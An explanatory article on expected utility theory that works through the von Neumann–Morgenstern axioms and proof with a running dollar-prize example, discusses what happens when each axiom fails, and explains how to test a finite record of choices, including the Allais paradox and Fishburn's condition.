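# Choosing as if by expected utility: what the axioms of consistency, continuity and independence show, and which other procedures make the same choices

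## What does it mean to choose as if maximising expected utility?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what each option will bring. An agent is anyone or anything that picks among options, such as a shopper, a firm or a program that places bets. Expected utility theory, the standard account of risky choice, holds that a rational agent chooses as if it had given a number to each possible outcome, multiplied each number by its probability, added up the products for each option and taken the option with the largest sum. In its modern form, the theory is about the choices, whether the agent reaches them by this calculation or in some other way.

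### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An *outcome* is whatever the agent ends up with. In a small example, the possible outcomes are prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars. A *lottery* is an option that yields each outcome with a known probability. "A 60% chance of 100 dollars" is shorthand for the lottery that yields 100 dollars with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Getting 50 dollars for sure is also a lottery, because it yields 50 dollars with probability 1.

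Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. A *mixture* yields lottery p with probability a and lottery r with probability 1 − a. For example, an agent might get 50 dollars if a fair coin lands heads and a 60% chance of 100 dollars if it lands tails. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.5 chance of 50 dollars, a 0.3 chance of 100 dollars and a 0.2 chance of nothing. Expected utility theory treats the coin flip and a single draw with those three probabilities as the same option. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would see them as different, but the theory can account for that enjoyment only if the suspense is included in the outcomes.

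A *preference* is a comparison between two options, but theorists disagree about what such a comparison consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts two readings. Many economists identify an agent's preferences with its choices, or its dispositions to choose. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable, which then explains the choice. The reading affects how easily an agent can meet the requirement to rank any two options. An agent that has to pick something meets it automatically on the choice reading, but on the judgement reading a person can easily fail it, since she may have no view on how two very different options compare. An observer who sees only the agent's choices has to use the choice reading.

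A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. The *expected utility* of a lottery L is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Let the three prizes have utilities 0, 0.7 and 1. The options so far, together with a 75% chance of 100 dollars, then compare as follows.

| Option | Average money | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
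| 60% chance of 100 dollars | 60 | 0.60 |
| Coin flip between 50 dollars and the 60% chance | 55 | 0.65 |
| 50 dollars for sure | 50 | 0.70 |
| 75% chance of 100 dollars | 75 | 0.75 |

An agent with these utilities takes 50 dollars for sure over a 60% chance of 100, and takes a 75% chance of 100 over 50 dollars for sure. The first choice costs ten dollars on average, so the agent is not maximising expected money. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.65, halfway between those of its two components, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of its parts' expected utilities, weighted by the mixing probabilities.

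### From utilities to choices

The oldest rule for valuing a gamble was to value it at its average payoff in money, without using utilities. Blaise Pascal worked out this rule in letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, as Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*.

Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, translated from a Latin paper of 1738, objected to valuing a gamble by its average payoff. Suppose a very poor man has a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability, so its average payoff is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man would not be unwise to sell it for 9,000, while a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. If he was right about both men, the ticket's payoffs and probabilities alone do not determine what it is worth to each person.

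Bernoulli's remedy was to value money by its usefulness to its owner. He assumed that a small gain dx adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to the owner's fortune x, so that dy = b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Summing these gains from a starting fortune a gives y = b·log(x/a), which rises more and more slowly as x grows. On this curve the ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to a man who owns 100, so he should accept an offer of 9,000 for it. A man with a million ducats who buys it for 9,000 gains the equivalent of about 950. Bernoulli ran the same kind of calculation for a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where 5 ships in 100 sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500, but the merchant should still buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and go without if he is richer.

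The utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 can also come from this curve. Someone who starts with 20 dollars would end up with 20, 70 or 120, and log(70/20) divided by log(120/20) is 0.70. In Bernoulli's theory, a person's wealth determines these utilities, which determine the choices, so this person refuses the 60% chance and accepts the 75% chance. For someone who starts with 1,000 dollars, the 50-dollar prize has a utility of only 0.51 on the same scale, so that person should take the 60% chance.

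Bernoulli allowed for exceptions to his logarithmic curve, such as a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom and so values the gain more than a poorer man would. Buchak adds that people may differ in how much satisfaction they get from money, and that the curve doesn't apply to outcomes other than money. The natural solution is to let each person have her own utility function, over outcomes of any kind. But then that function has to be found, and it isn't clear that people can work out their precise utilities by introspection.

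### From choices to utilities

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utility from an agent's preferences, without relying on introspection. They proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms (here, consistency, continuity and independence), there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. A formula that ranks the lotteries this way is a *representation* of the agent's preferences.

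The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to illustrate how strength of preference can be measured. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok between the other two, you consider a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until you find the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

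The same method works with the money prizes. An observer offers the agent a choice between 50 dollars for sure and a chance of 100 dollars, and varies the chance until the agent finds the two equally good. For the agent in the example, this happens at 70%. That is its *indifference probability* for 50 dollars, so 50 dollars gets a utility of 0.7. The agent's two choices, refusing a 60% chance and accepting a 75% chance, only place the number between 0.6 and 0.75.

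Setting the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1 is a convention, like the choice of a temperature scale. If they are set at 1 and 5 instead, 50 dollars has a utility of 3.8, the 60% and 75% chances have expected utilities of 3.4 and 4, and the choices stay the same. Any such rescaling keeps 50 dollars 70% of the way from the worst prize to the best. A change that preserves only the order of the prizes can alter which option has the higher expected utility. For example, utilities of 0, 0.2 and 1 keep the three prizes in order but give the 60% chance a higher expected utility than 50 dollars for sure, even though the agent chooses the 50 dollars.

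The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers might both be indifferent at exactly 3/4, even though one has always longed to visit Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option.

Since Vilfredo Pareto, around the start of the twentieth century, many economists had relied on rankings and distrusted talk of measurable satisfaction, so some saw the new numbers as a step backwards. *The Early Debates*, on the HET Website, names Paul Samuelson and William Baumol among the early critics who condemned expected utility on this ground, and answers that the utilities of outcomes "are not primitives" in the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bernoulli can say that the agent turns down the 60% chance because 50 dollars has utility 0.7. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, 50 dollars has that utility because the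 agent is indifferent between it and the 70% chance. Explaining the indifference by the 0.7 would then be circular, unless other evidence about the agent supported the explanation.

### The pattern of choices and the procedure behind it

Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction "maximise expected utility". On the first, an agent who already has a utility function is to maximise its expectation. On the second, the instruction means "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize", and only this wider demand is equivalent to obeying the axioms. An agent can meet it without ever having thought about utilities, and her utility function may be "opaque" to her, in Buchak's word.

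The wider demand concerns a pattern of choices and leaves open the *decision procedure*, the steps by which the agent arrives at each choice. For example, two devices might choose in different ways between lotteries over the three prizes, where every probability is a multiple of 5%. One is a calculator that stores the utilities 0, 0.7 and 1, works out the expected utility of both options and picks the larger. The other is a stored table of answers. There are 231 such lotteries, which form 26,565 pairs, and the table has one entry for each pair: "first", "second" or "either". If the entries are right, the table agrees with the calculator on every question, although it stores no utilities and does no arithmetic on probabilities.

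The two devices make the same choices by different procedures, but only for probabilities on the 5% grid. For a 62.5% chance of 100 dollars, the calculator still gives an answer, but the table has no entry. A larger table could include that probability, but no finite table can include every probability between 0 and 1.

The philosopher Ned Block drew the same distinction in the debate about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he describes two systems that behave exactly alike, and would still do so if given different inputs, but that process information differently. He defines psychologism as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. Whatever one thinks of that doctrine, two systems could also make the same choices among lotteries through different processing.

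Procedures that differ only slightly can also produce the same choices. A third device might compute each option's expected utility, square it, and compare the squares. It would get 0.49 for the sure 50 dollars, 0.36 for the 60% chance and about 0.56 for the 75% chance. Squaring keeps non-negative numbers in order, so this device makes the same choices as the calculator, even though the numbers it compares are not expected utilities.

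### "Without an explicit utility function"

The claim that an agent chooses this way without an explicit utility function could mean that the agent stores no numbers for outcomes, or that it never computes an *option value*, a single number for a whole option, before it compares the options. The calculator stores the numbers and computes the values, while the table of answers does neither. An agent can also do one without the other.

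An agent could store the numbers 0, 0.7 and 1 for prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars, but look only at what changes when it swaps one option for another. Swapping a sure 50 dollars for a 60% chance of 100 would remove all the probability from the 50-dollar prize, a loss of 0.7, and move 0.6 of it to the 100-dollar prize, a gain of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 would go to the prize of 0 and add nothing. The net change is −0.1, so the agent declines the swap. It calculates this number for the pair of options, without assigning a number to either option separately.

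Another agent might store no utilities and still compute a value for each option. It could use a *benchmark*, a random payoff, independent of the options, that is 50 dollars with probability 0.7 and 100 dollars with probability 0.3. The agent values each option by the probability that it equals or beats the benchmark. That probability is 70% for 50 dollars, 60% for the 60% chance of 100 dollars, and 75% for the 75% chance of 100 dollars. These probabilities match the expected utilities in the table above. A sceptic could fairly reply that the 0.7 in the benchmark is really the utility of 50 dollars.

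Even in simpler cases, it can be unclear whether an agent stores a utility. An agent might only ever choose between 50 dollars for sure and some chance of 100, and take the gamble if the chance is above 70%. The 0.7 it stores equals the utility of 50 dollars, on a scale where 0 dollars has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 1, but the agent uses it only as a cut-off and never multiplies it by anything. The rule doesn't cover even slightly different choices, such as an even chance of 50 or 100 dollars against an 80% chance of 100. An agent that calculates expected utility would value these options at 0.85 and 0.80 and choose the first.

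Buchak's point about opacity is separate, since it concerns what an agent knows about herself. A gambler's procedure may use utilities that she couldn't state, and a gambler who has written hers down may never consult them when she bets.

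## How do consistency, continuity and independence produce a utility function?

So far, the utility of 0.7 for 50 dollars records only that the agent is indifferent between 50 dollars and a 70% chance of 100 dollars. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, this number also determines every other choice the agent makes among lotteries over 0, 50 and 100 dollars.

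### The axioms

Let p, q and r be any lotteries. The expression p ≽ q means the agent finds p at least as good as q. If p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, the agent finds p better than q, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written p ~ q. The mixture ap + (1 − a)r gives p with probability a and r with probability 1 − a.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
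| Completeness | For any p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p | The agent can compare 50 dollars with any chance of 100 |
| Transitivity | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r | A 75% chance of 100 is better than 50 dollars, and 50 dollars is better than a 60% chance, so the 75% chance is better than the 60% chance |
| Continuity | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then q ~ ap + (1 − a)r for some a between 0 and 1 | Some chance of 100 dollars is exactly as good as 50 dollars |
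| Independence | If 0 < a ≤ 1, then p ≽ q exactly when ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r | The agent prefers 50 dollars to a 60% chance of 100, so it also prefers a coin flip between 50 dollars and nothing to a coin flip between the 60% chance and nothing |

Completeness and transitivity together make up consistency.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability a. The agent gets r on tails whatever it chooses, and p or q on heads depending on its choice. The two mixtures differ only in what happens on heads, so the agent can compare them by comparing p with q. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call the logic of the axiom "procedural" for this reason. The axiom also means that if p and q are equally good, replacing one with the other inside a larger lottery leaves that lottery exactly as good as before. The proof depends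 on such substitutions.

### The theorem

Suppose that the list of possible outcomes is finite. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q).

Another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if v(x) = αu(x) + β for every outcome x, where α is a positive number and β is any number. (If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, every constant function works.)

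It is easy to check that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Its ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so mixing p and q with r multiplies both expected utilities by a and adds the same amount, (1 − a)EU(r), to each. Neither operation changes which is larger, and independence follows. For continuity, the required mixing probability is

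a = (EU(q) − EU(r)) / (EU(p) − EU(r)),

which comes to 0.7 when q is 50 dollars, p is 100 dollars and r is nothing. The harder task is to start from the axioms, which contain no utilities, and arrive at a utility function.

### From the axioms to the utilities

Osborne and Rubinstein's proof matches every lottery with a chance of the best outcome that the agent considers equally good. The agent can compare any two outcomes, and its ranking has no cycles, so a finite list has a best outcome and a worst one. In the example these are 100 dollars and 0 dollars. If the best and worst were equally good, the agent would be indifferent between all outcomes and, by independence, between all lotteries. Assigning every outcome a utility of 0 would then represent its preferences. In the remaining case, the best outcome is strictly better than the worst, and B(c) denotes the lottery that yields the best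 with probability c and the worst otherwise. For example, B(0.6) is a 60% chance of 100 dollars and a 40% chance of 0 dollars.

Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, and some rankings that violate independence do not always prefer the higher chance. For example, independence makes a 75% chance of 100 dollars better than a 60% chance. The 75% chance is better than nothing, because it replaces nothing with 100 dollars in three quarters of cases. The 60% chance is the same lottery as an 80% chance of holding the 75% chance, and otherwise nothing, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It differs from holding the 75% chance for sure only in the remaining 20% of cases, where it gives nothing instead of the 75% chance. By independence, the 75% chance is therefore better. The same argument works for any chances c > d, because B(d) is a mixture of B(c), with weight d/c,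 and the worst outcome.

For any outcome x strictly between the best and the worst, some chance of the best outcome is, by continuity, exactly as good as x. The proof uses this chance, called the indifference probability of x, as u(x). Each x has only one indifference probability. If 50 dollars were exactly as good as both a 70% and a 72% chance of 100 dollars, transitivity would make those two chances equally good, but the agent prefers the higher one. Outcomes tied with the best get a utility of 1, and outcomes tied with the worst get 0. The axioms guarantee that 50 dollars has an indifference probability, but they don't fix its value, which could be 0.7 for one agent and 0.55 for another.

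Independence then lets the agent replace 50 dollars with a 70% chance of 100 dollars in any lottery. The coin flip between 50 dollars and a 60% chance of 100 dollars is exactly as good as a coin flip between a 70% chance and a 60% chance of 100 dollars, which is a 65% chance of 100 dollars. The same replacement works for a lottery that yields 50 dollars with probability 0.8, 100 dollars with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.1. After the replacement, the agent can win 100 dollars directly, with probability 0.1, or through the 50-dollar prize, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the lottery is exactly as good as a 66% chance of 100 dollars.

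A lottery with many intermediate outcomes takes more replacements, one for each of them. Every replacement leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was, and transitivity links the original to the final version. In the final version only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is the formula for expected utility, although nobody assumed that the agent multiplies utilities by probabilities or adds up the results. Each product is the chance of drawing a particular outcome and then winning the lottery that replaced it. Adding the products gives the total chance of winning, because only one of these outcomes can be drawn. This step relies on the rule that a two-stage lottery is the same option as a single draw with the same overall probabilities.

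The coin flip is as good as a 65% chance of 100 dollars, and the other lottery is as good as a 66% chance. A higher chance is better, so the agent prefers the other lottery, even though it pays 50 dollars on average and the coin flip pays 55. If the agent's indifference probability for 50 dollars were below two thirds, the same calculation would favour the coin flip. In general, p is as good as B(EU(p)) and q is as good as B(EU(q)), so the agent prefers whichever has the higher expected utility.

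The uniqueness clause follows from the indifference probabilities. Suppose that v also represents the agent's preferences. Since 50 dollars is exactly as good as a 70% chance of 100, v must satisfy

v(50) = 0.7v(100) + 0.3v(0) = v(0) + 0.7(v(100) − v(0)).

So fixing v(0) and v(100) also fixes v(50) and the utility of every other outcome. Here β is v(0), and α is v(100) − v(0), which is positive because 100 dollars is better than nothing. This also holds for the device that squares each option's expected utility, since it does not change the outcomes' utilities.

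### The proof as a way of choosing

An agent could use the steps of the proof to make its choices. It would have to remember that it is willing to swap 50 dollars for a 70% chance of 100 dollars, and vice versa. When offered two lotteries, it would make this swap wherever 50 dollars appears, work out its chance of ending up with 100 dollars in each, and choose the lottery with the higher chance. It wouldn't need the concept of utility to do this. To this agent, 65% and 66% are chances of winning 100 dollars in lotteries that it finds as good as the ones on offer.

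However, the agent does compute an option value, which equals the expected utility in the example, and a sceptic could call the remembered 70% a utility, as with the benchmark. The agent's arithmetic is nearly the same as the calculator's, but it got its numbers in a different way and takes them to measure something different.

The procedure is simpler for an agent who cares only whether an outcome is good enough. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a person who divides prizes into good and bad and prefers the lottery with the higher total probability of a good one. For example, a traveller who needs 50 dollars for a ticket home and has no use for more counts 50 and 100 dollars as good and 0 dollars as bad. For each lottery, she only has to add the probabilities of 50 and 100 dollars. Her choices maximise expected utility, with a utility of 0 for 0 dollars and 1 for either 50 or 100 dollars.

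The proof shows that the agent is indifferent between the coin flip and a 65% chance of 100 dollars, but not that it thinks of the 65% chance when offered the coin flip. An agent that looks up its choices in the stored table has the entry "either" for this pair, and it doesn't use that entry to make its other choices.

### More general versions and a machine-checked proof

The proof relies on a best and a worst outcome, but sums of money have no upper limit. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, shows how to extend the proof to such cases. We assign utilities of 0 and 1 to two outcomes, say 0 and 100 dollars, and apply the proof to any range of options that includes both. An outcome better than 100 dollars then gets a utility greater than 1. If 100 dollars is as good as an 80% chance of 200 dollars and a 20% chance of nothing, then 200 dollars has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A wider range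 gives 200 dollars the same utility, because both scales share the points 0 and 1.

Denti's lecture note is mainly about a more general theorem, which the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953. Their options need not be lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. They can be the members of any set whose members the agent can mix in given proportions, provided that the mixing follows the ordinary algebra of probabilities. Herstein and Milnor also assumed less about independence. They required only that if x and y are equally good, an even mixture of x with z is exactly as good as an even mixture of y with z. For continuity, they required that a preference survives in the limit: if ax + (1 − a)y is at least as good as z for a sequence of probabilities a, it is also at least as good at the probability that the sequence approaches, and likewise for "at most as good". From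 these conditions and consistency they derived a function U that represents the preferences and satisfies

U(ax + (1 − a)y) = aU(x) + (1 − a)U(y).

Expected utility is the special case in which the options are lotteries. The utility of an outcome is then the value of U for getting that outcome for sure, and the equation makes U the probability-weighted sum of these utilities. Denti notes that the weaker form of independence makes the proof much harder.

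*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the theorem for finitely many outcomes in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference. Li's continuity axiom requires only that some mixture of p and r is better than q and that some other mixture is worse, so the proof has to show that an exact point of indifference exists. To find the indifference probability of 50 dollars, Li takes the greatest lower bound of the set of chances of 100 dollars that are better than 50 dollars. If the chance at this bound were itself better than 50 dollars, then by continuity the agent could mix in a little of the worst outcome and still have something better than 50 dollars. A chance below the bound would then belong to the set, which is impossible. If the chance at the bound were worse than 50 dollars, the agent could mix in a little of the best outcome and still have something worse, so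 the bound would have to be higher. By completeness, the agent must therefore be indifferent between the chance at the bound and 50 dollars.

The computer confirms that the conclusions follow from the axioms as Li typed them, but not that these are the intended axioms, and Li's continuity axiom contains a slip. It applies whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q can be p itself. It then requires some mixture of p and r to be better than p, while independence makes every such mixture worse than p. Only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both. The greatest-lower-bound argument works if the axiom instead requires p ≻ q ≻ r and outcomes tied with the best or the worst are handled separately. The uniqueness proof doesn't use continuity, so the slip doesn't affect it. The appendix also only outlines the final step of the existence proof, from the indifference probabilities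 to the ranking of all lotteries. The theorem itself is not in doubt, since the textbook proof is short enough to check by hand, but the published formalisation adds less certainty than "machine-verified" suggests.

### What becomes possible without each axiom

Without transitivity, preferences can run in a circle. A traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. No utility function fits these preferences, because Cardiff's utility would have to be higher than itself. The other axioms don't exclude such a cycle, even if the traveller also has to rank lotteries over the three cities. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which lottery p makes Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam more likely than lottery q does, and suppose that the traveller prefers p to q whenever the product

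(d₁ − d₂)(d₂ − d₃)(d₃ − d₁)

is positive, prefers q when it is negative and is indifferent when it is zero. For Cardiff against Bangkok, the differences are 1, −1 and 0, and the product is 2. It is also 2 for Bangkok against Amsterdam and for Amsterdam against Cardiff. The rule gives an answer for every pair, so it is complete. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks all three differences in the same proportion and leaves the sign of the product unchanged, so the rule satisfies independence. It satisfies continuity because the product changes smoothly with the probabilities and has to pass through zero on its way from negative to positive. A seller could charge such a traveller for each exchange around the circle, which is the money-pump argument against cycles.

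Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. Denti gives the example of an agent that is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by at most some tiny amount. If its preferences were transitive, a long enough chain of such steps would make it indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. An agent that ignores single cents but would rather have the billion therefore violates transitivity, though there seems to be little wrong with its preferences.

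Without completeness, an agent may be unable to rank some pairs of lotteries. Suppose a woman prefers 50 dollars to any chance of 100 dollars up to 65%, prefers any chance of 80% or more to the 50 dollars, and cannot rank the 50 dollars against the chances in between. Two utility functions together can describe her preferences. One gives 50 dollars a utility of 0.65 and the other 0.8, and she finds one lottery at least as good as another when both functions give it at least as high an expected utility. Denti credits the first theory of incomplete preferences to Robert Aumann in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok characterised the incomplete preferences over lotteries that a set of utility functions can represent, where p ≽ q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's on every function in the set. Aryal (2025) argues in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*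 that replacing the set with a single function would either discard information about the preferences or force an arbitrary compromise. A utility of 0.72 for 50 dollars would imply that the woman prefers a 75% chance of 100 dollars to the 50 dollars, although she cannot rank them.

Her lack of a view is different from indifference. If a 75% chance of 100 dollars were exactly as good to her as 50 dollars, a 76% chance would be better than 50 dollars, but she can't rank the 76% chance either. No chance of 100 dollars is exactly as good to her as 50 dollars, so the proof fails at the step that requires an indifference probability. Her preferences also violate continuity as defined in the table, though they satisfy Herstein and Milnor's version. If she has to choose anyway, she might take a 75% chance over 50 dollars one day and 50 dollars over a 76% chance the next, and she would always take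 the 76% chance over the 75% chance. An observer who treated every choice as a preference would record a cycle, although her preferences are only incomplete.

Without continuity, an agent can refuse to trade one concern for another at any rate. Suppose it prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of ending up with nothing, and looks at the chance of 100 dollars only to break ties. This ranking is *lexicographic*, like the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent prefers 100 dollars to 50 and 50 dollars to nothing. But it also prefers 50 dollars for sure to any chance of 100 short of certainty, even 99.99%, so no indifference probability exists. To represent these preferences, u(50) would have to be at least as high as every number below 1, yet lower than u(100), which is 1. The ranking still satisfies completeness,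 transitivity and independence. Two numbers per lottery can represent it, if the second is compared only when the first are equal.

Without independence, the agent can judge a lottery by its worst possible outcome, like the person Osborne and Rubinstein call a pessimist. A pessimist finds 50 dollars for sure as good as a lottery that yields 100 dollars with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4, because the worst outcome of both is 50 dollars. Independence would require him to prefer the lottery, which replaces 50 dollars with 100 in 60% of cases. He also finds a 60% and a 75% chance of 100 dollars equally good, since either could leave him with nothing, so a higher chance of the best outcome is not always better. His ranking also violates continuity, because he finds any lottery with some chance of nothing as bad as nothing, and so no such lottery can match 50 dollars.

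Another ranking in Osborne and Rubinstein's book violates only independence. Someone has no preference between several holiday destinations but can pack for only one of them, so she ranks lotteries by the probability of the most likely destination. Going to Cardiff for sure and going to Bangkok for sure are equally good. Mixing each evenly with Cardiff gives Cardiff for sure in the first case and a coin flip between the two cities in the second. Independence requires these mixtures to be equally good, but the traveller prefers the first because she knows what to pack.

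A preference for fairness has the opposite effect. A parent who has one gift and two children may be indifferent about which child gets it and still prefer to toss a coin. Independence implies that the toss is only as good as handing the gift to either child. A defender of the axiom can reply that the outcomes are badly described, because getting the gift after a fair toss is a different outcome from simply getting it. That seems right about the parent, but if outcomes may include how they came about, a defender can explain away almost any violation of independence, and the axiom then excludes very little.

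### Why continuity has a different standing

Decision theorists usually defend consistency and independence as requirements of rationality. An agent whose preferences form a cycle is exposed to the money pump. The argument for independence is that the coin will land only one way, so what the agent would have got had it landed the other way seems irrelevant to the choice between p and q. Neither defence is conclusive, and many people's choices violate independence in the pattern that Maurice Allais described. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality than independence or the ban on cycles, since it seems odd to call someone irrational for having no view.

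Continuity usually gets a more modest defence. Li calls it "perhaps the most technical axiom". It mainly ensures that ordinary numbers are enough to measure the agent's preferences, and violations of it are very hard to observe. For example, suppose the agent who always minimises the chance of ending up with nothing is offered only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 5%. A utility of 0.96 for 50 dollars then reproduces all of its choices, including the tie-breaks, because a difference of 5 percentage points in the chance of nothing always outweighs any gain elsewhere. With multiples of 1%, a utility of 0.995 works. Some utility below 1 reproduces the choices however fine the grid is. Only the complete ranking, with every probability between 0 and 1, rules out every such utility.

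Continuity may still be more than a technical assumption. It implies that for any three outcomes, however far apart in value, the agent would accept some risk of the worst for a chance of getting the best instead of the one in between. Suppose the outcomes are a painless death, a dull evening and a pleasant evening. Some people will say that no risk of death is worth a better evening. Most of them cross busy roads to get to dinner, though, which suggests that their choices satisfy the axiom despite what they say. But someone who really did refuse every such risk would not be contradicting herself, and the usual money pumps would not work against her, since her ranking has no cycles.

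## How does an observer fit a utility function to a finite record of choices?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from an agent who has ranked every pair of lotteries. An observer has only a *record*, a finite list of the agent's choices between pairs of lotteries. The record *fits expected utility* if some utility function gives every chosen lottery a higher expected utility than the rejected one. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that a record can fail to fit expected utility even when checking it against each axiom in turn finds no violation.

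### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous record of this kind in 1953. It consists of two choices among four lotteries, with prizes in francs.

| Lottery | Nothing | 100 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often choose D over C because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and D's prize is five times as large.

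The expected utility of A minus that of B is

0.11u(100m) − 0.10u(500m) − 0.01u(0),

and the expected utility of C minus that of D is exactly the same expression. If it is positive, the agent should choose A and C. If it is negative, the agent should choose B and D. No utility function yields A and D.

Even so, the two choices break none of the axioms as written. Transitivity and continuity apply to three lotteries ranked in order, and no lottery appears in both choices. The record leaves some pairs unranked, but only because nobody asked about them. Independence applies when mixing both lotteries in one pair with the same third lottery produces the other pair. Such mixing always shrinks the difference between two lotteries, and C differs from D by exactly as much as A differs from B, so neither pair is a mixture of the other.

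The conflict involves a choice that isn't in the record, between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. A and B both give 100 million with probability 0.89. In the other 11% of cases, A gives 100 million and B gives the 10/11 chance. C and D offer the same two alternatives, respectively, in that 11% of cases, and nothing in the other 89%. If the agent prefers the certain 100 million, independence requires it to choose A and C, and if it prefers the 10/11 chance, independence requires B and D. Either preference would conflict with one of the recorded choices, but the observer never offered the agent this choice. Lim and Strzalecki point out that a computer program that checked each axiom against the record would find no violation. To detect the conflict, it would also have to derive what the axioms imply about a continuum of lotteries outside the record.

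### Fishburn's condition

In 1975 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave a condition that refers only to the choices in the record. For each choice, we subtract the rejected lottery's probabilities from the chosen lottery's. A utility function fits the record if and only if no weighted average of these differences is zero, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the Allais record the differences are (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10) and (0.01, −0.11, 0.10). Their average with equal weights is zero, so no utility function fits.

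In a longer example, the observer adds a third choice to the two already on record for the agent with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars. In the last column of the table, 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 100 dollars has a utility of 1.

| Choice | Difference, in the order (0, 50, 100) | Requirement on u(50) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars over a 60% chance of 100 | (−0.4, 1, −0.6) | Above 0.6 |
| 75% chance of 100 over 50 dollars | (0.25, −1, 0.75) | Below 0.75 |
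| 28% chance of 100 over a 50% chance of 50 | (0.22, −0.5, 0.28) | Below 0.56 |

The first two choices put the utility of 50 dollars between 0.6 and 0.75, and the third contradicts the first. The three differences, multiplied by 19/30, 4/30 and 1, add up to zero. Dividing these multipliers by their sum turns them into the weights of an average, about 0.358, 0.075 and 0.566.

Suppose a random device picks one of the three questions, with these weights as probabilities, and the agent receives the lottery it chose there. Overall, it gets nothing with probability 42.6%, 50 dollars with probability 35.8% and 100 dollars with probability 21.5%. Its overall chances would be the same if it received the rejected lottery each time. But if we replace the rejected lotteries with the chosen ones, one at a time, independence implies that the agent prefers the result of each replacement to what it had before.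 By transitivity, the agent would have to prefer a lottery to itself.

The three choices conflict only when taken together. Without the second, a utility function fits the other two, but it gives 0 dollars a utility of 1, 50 dollars 0.42 and 100 dollars 0, as if the agent disliked money. If the observer assumes that more money is better, the first and third choices conflict on their own. Lim and Strzalecki build this assumption into the test by adding a difference for each comparison of two sums of money, as if the agent had also chosen 100 dollars over 50 and 50 over 0.

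One half of the proof of Fishburn's condition is easy. If a utility function u fits, each chosen lottery has a higher expected utility than the rejected one. Multiplying the difference in each outcome's probability by that outcome's utility and adding up the products therefore gives a positive number. The same calculation gives a positive number for any weighted average of these differences, so the average can't be zero for every outcome.

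The other half is geometric. With three outcomes, each difference is a point in three-dimensional space. The coordinates of each point add up to zero, so all the points lie in one plane through zero, and their weighted averages fill out the segment, triangle or other polygon that they span. If this shape does not contain zero, the coordinates of w, its closest point to zero, can serve as the utilities. For any difference d, w·d is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If w·d were less than w·w, a small step from w towards d would lead to a point in the shape closer to zero than w. No such point exists, so every difference satisfies w·d ≥ w·w, which is positive. Mathematicians call this a separating-hyperplane argument because the plane through w at right angles to the line from zero to w separates zero from the shape.

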